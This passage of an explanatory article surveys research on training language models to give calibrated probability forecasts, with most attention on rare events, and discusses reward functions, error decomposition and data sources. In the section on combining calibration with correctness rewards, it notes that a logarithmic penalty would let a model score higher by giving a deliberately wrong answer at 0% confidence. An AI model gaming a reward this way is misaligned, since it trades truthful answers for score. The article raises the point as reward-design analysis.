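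All five rewards improved the Brier score. The logarithmic reward cut the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, not far above the roughly 0.03 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get by chance with this many questions. Beta(8,8), which gives a model almost no reason to prefer 1% to 3%, improved calibration least. Beta(2,8) did nearly as well as the logarithmic reward, but it would be a poor choice for very likely events because it rewards 97% and 99% almost equally.

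The trained models also gave many more low probabilities than the original model. This makes sense when fewer than three in ten events happen, but it doesn't show that forecasts of 1% became accurate. Even if 100 of the test questions had been about events with a 1% chance, only about one of those events would have happened, which is too few to check such forecasts.

### Bias, information and noise

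Turtel and colleagues also estimated why the Brier scores improved, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. The method divides a difference in scores into three parts. *Bias* is a general lean toward "yes" or "no". *Information* is variation in the forecasts that helps predict the outcomes, and *noise* is the remaining variation.

The logarithmic and Brier rewards both reduced the estimated Brier score by about 10%. With the logarithmic reward, 6.1 percentage points of this came from less bias, 2.6 from less noise and 1.3 from more information. With the Brier reward, 5.8 points came from less bias, 0.4 from less noise and 3.7 from more information. Averaging repeated forecasts can reduce noise but can't add information that none of them contains, so the Brier-trained model, whose noise had fallen less, should gain more from repetition. It did gain more when the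 researchers took the median of five forecasts, which lowered its Brier score to 0.161 and the log-trained model's to 0.163.

Over half of the improvement thus came from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, which log-odds scaling could probably have done without training. Xu and colleagues warn that training may get credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler correction would remove, and the study did not correct the original model's forecasts for comparison. Scaling could not have improved the ranking of events, though, because it leaves their order unchanged. The "bias" in this method also differs from the favorite-longshot bias, because a model that overstates the probability of unlikely events and understates that of likely ones by the same amount can have no general tendency in either direction.

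Three of the five rewards had only one training run, while the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The average calibration error was 0.043 with the logarithmic reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, but the worst logarithmic run (0.063) was worse than the best Brier run (0.059). In the repeated runs, the Brier reward no longer had a small advantage in Brier score, but it still had an advantage in information. Answer lengths also differed greatly between rewards, from about 360 to 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers did not tune the training settings for each reward.

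The most important limit for rare events is that the researchers clipped all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% therefore earned the same reward, and the experiment provides no evidence about probabilities below 0.1%.

Clipping makes training steadier by capping the logarithmic penalty, here at 6.9. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the same model trained more stably with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one, and suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded. After training on about 10,000 questions, the model slightly outscored the best general models on a set of Metaculus questions.

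An earlier study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), also used a clipped logarithmic reward. It trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 from Metaculus. The model's calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave an error of 0.229, so noise reduction alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Adding calibration to a reward for correct answers

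As noted earlier, a reward that depends only on correct answers does nothing to lower a model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². A more reliable answer always earns more, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be certain about.

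A logarithmic penalty would break this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving one.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, training with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. The improvement carried over only partly to six other question sets, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46.

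This reward would do little to improve a model's calibration on rare events. If "no" has a 99% chance of being right, a model that answers "no" with 95% confidence instead of 99% loses only 0.0016 of an expected reward of about 0.98.

### Evidence, forecasts and decisions

Most of these experiments gave the model a fixed set of news articles. In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well. They divide forecasting error into an *information gap*, caused by evidence the model failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, the difference between the probability its evidence supports and the one it states. The reporting gap is broader than a reporting distortion as defined earlier, because it also includes errors in judging the evidence.

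The researchers measured the two gains by swapping evidence between models. When the original GLM-4.5-Air read the articles that the trained version had found, its Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) improved by 0.016. When the trained version read the articles that the original had found, it beat the original by 0.060. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The trained version also beat the original by 0.035 when neither had any articles.

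The training set had 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events, with several dates for each event. Using several dates instead of one improved the score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra forecasts reuse the same outcomes, so a coup that didn't happen still counts as one "no", however many times the model forecast it.

Ye and colleagues also extended the analysis of GRPO's division to questions with more than two outcomes. The division can make forecasts for these questions too extreme, make them too moderate, or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much the rewards vary for each outcome. In their runs, it made forecasts too extreme.

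A model with accurate probabilities can still make poor choices. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to choose consistently. They asked each model for a probability, such as the chance that a student would drop out. Then they stated the costs of acting wrongly and of failing to act, and asked for the probability again along with a decision. The training examples paired the model's original probability with the decision that had the lowest expected cost.

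Before training, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also shifted those probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation. Training reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, made inconsistent decisions in fewer than 2% of cases on problems with a familiar form. All the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of payoff.

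This training can correct a choice that doesn't match the model's estimate, but it can't correct a wrong estimate, because the training target didn't include outcomes. A model that gives a 5% probability to an event with a 1% chance would learn to keep that estimate and act on it. The decisions also couldn't distinguish 5% from 1%, because the lowest threshold for action was 9.1%.

### Why rare events teach so little

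Suppose 350 of 7,000 training questions concern events with a 1% chance. On average, 3.5 of them will happen. But in about one training set in ten, either none or at least seven will happen, so the model will learn from a frequency of zero or at least 2%.

Individual updates also differ in size. Suppose the model's forecasts vary between 1% and 5%. Under the logarithmic score, the 1% forecast scores 0.04 higher if the event doesn't happen, and the 5% forecast scores 1.61 higher if it does. Training therefore consists of many small downward updates and an occasional upward one about 40 times as large. The signal gets weaker as events get rarer. Stating twice the true probability worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 0.003 when the true probability is 1%, and by about 0.0003 when it is 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for the same error falls a hundredfold, from 0.0001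 to 0.000001.

Rounding can remove the training signal. If all eight forecasts for a question are 5%, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the outcome. Training can't reinforce a forecast of 1% that the model never writes. Mantic's method avoids this by having the model describe when an event is likely to happen and calculating the probability from that description. For example, if the model estimates that a certain kind of accident happens about once in 30 years, the chance in a given month is 0.28%, a number the model would be unlikely to write directly.

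### Larger samples, simulations and known chances

Turtel and colleagues automatically generated 100,000 questions for their 2025 study. With the same share of rare events, that many questions would include 5,000 about rare events, of which about 50 would happen. That is enough to tell 1% from 2%, provided the outcomes are recorded correctly. As calculated earlier, recording 2% of outcomes wrongly makes 1% events appear to happen 3% of the time, and a model trained on those outcomes would learn to predict 3%.

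Automatic labeling can make unlikely events look more common than they are. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model decides from later news what happened, and the researchers discard unclear cases. Newspapers report coups but seldom report that no coup took place. If more "no" cases than "yes" cases are discarded for lack of evidence, the remaining data will overstate the chance of a coup. Question quality also matters. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated from news made forecasts worse, while training on a carefully selected set helped.

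*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends public databases, such as economic statistics, as another source. These record quiet months as reliably as dramatic ones. Levy suggests asking for numbers or dates instead of yes-or-no answers, since each result then gives information about the whole range of possibilities. For example, a forecast of next month's inflation can be wrong by a little or a lot even if no crisis occurs. But the model's probability of a crisis would still depend on the shape it assumes for the tail of the distribution.

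Training on questions with known probabilities removes the noise that comes from using outcomes. If the answer to a card problem is 1%, a developer can reward the model for saying 1%, whereas telling 1% from 2% by outcomes takes hundreds of questions. This training could teach a model to use small numbers and to report its estimates accurately, but not how often governments fall.

Simulations lie between real outcomes and human estimates. A developer could run a simulated flood thousands of times and use the resulting frequency as the target. For very rare events, splitting the event into stages takes fewer runs. If one run in ten reaches a first water level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those floods the town, the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, and the developer can estimate each stage from a few hundred runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper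 Evaluation* multiplies probabilities in this way to estimate how often a language model will produce a particular harmful output, at probabilities as low as one in a billion. A model trained on simulated floods would learn the simulator's probabilities, including any errors its human designers built in.
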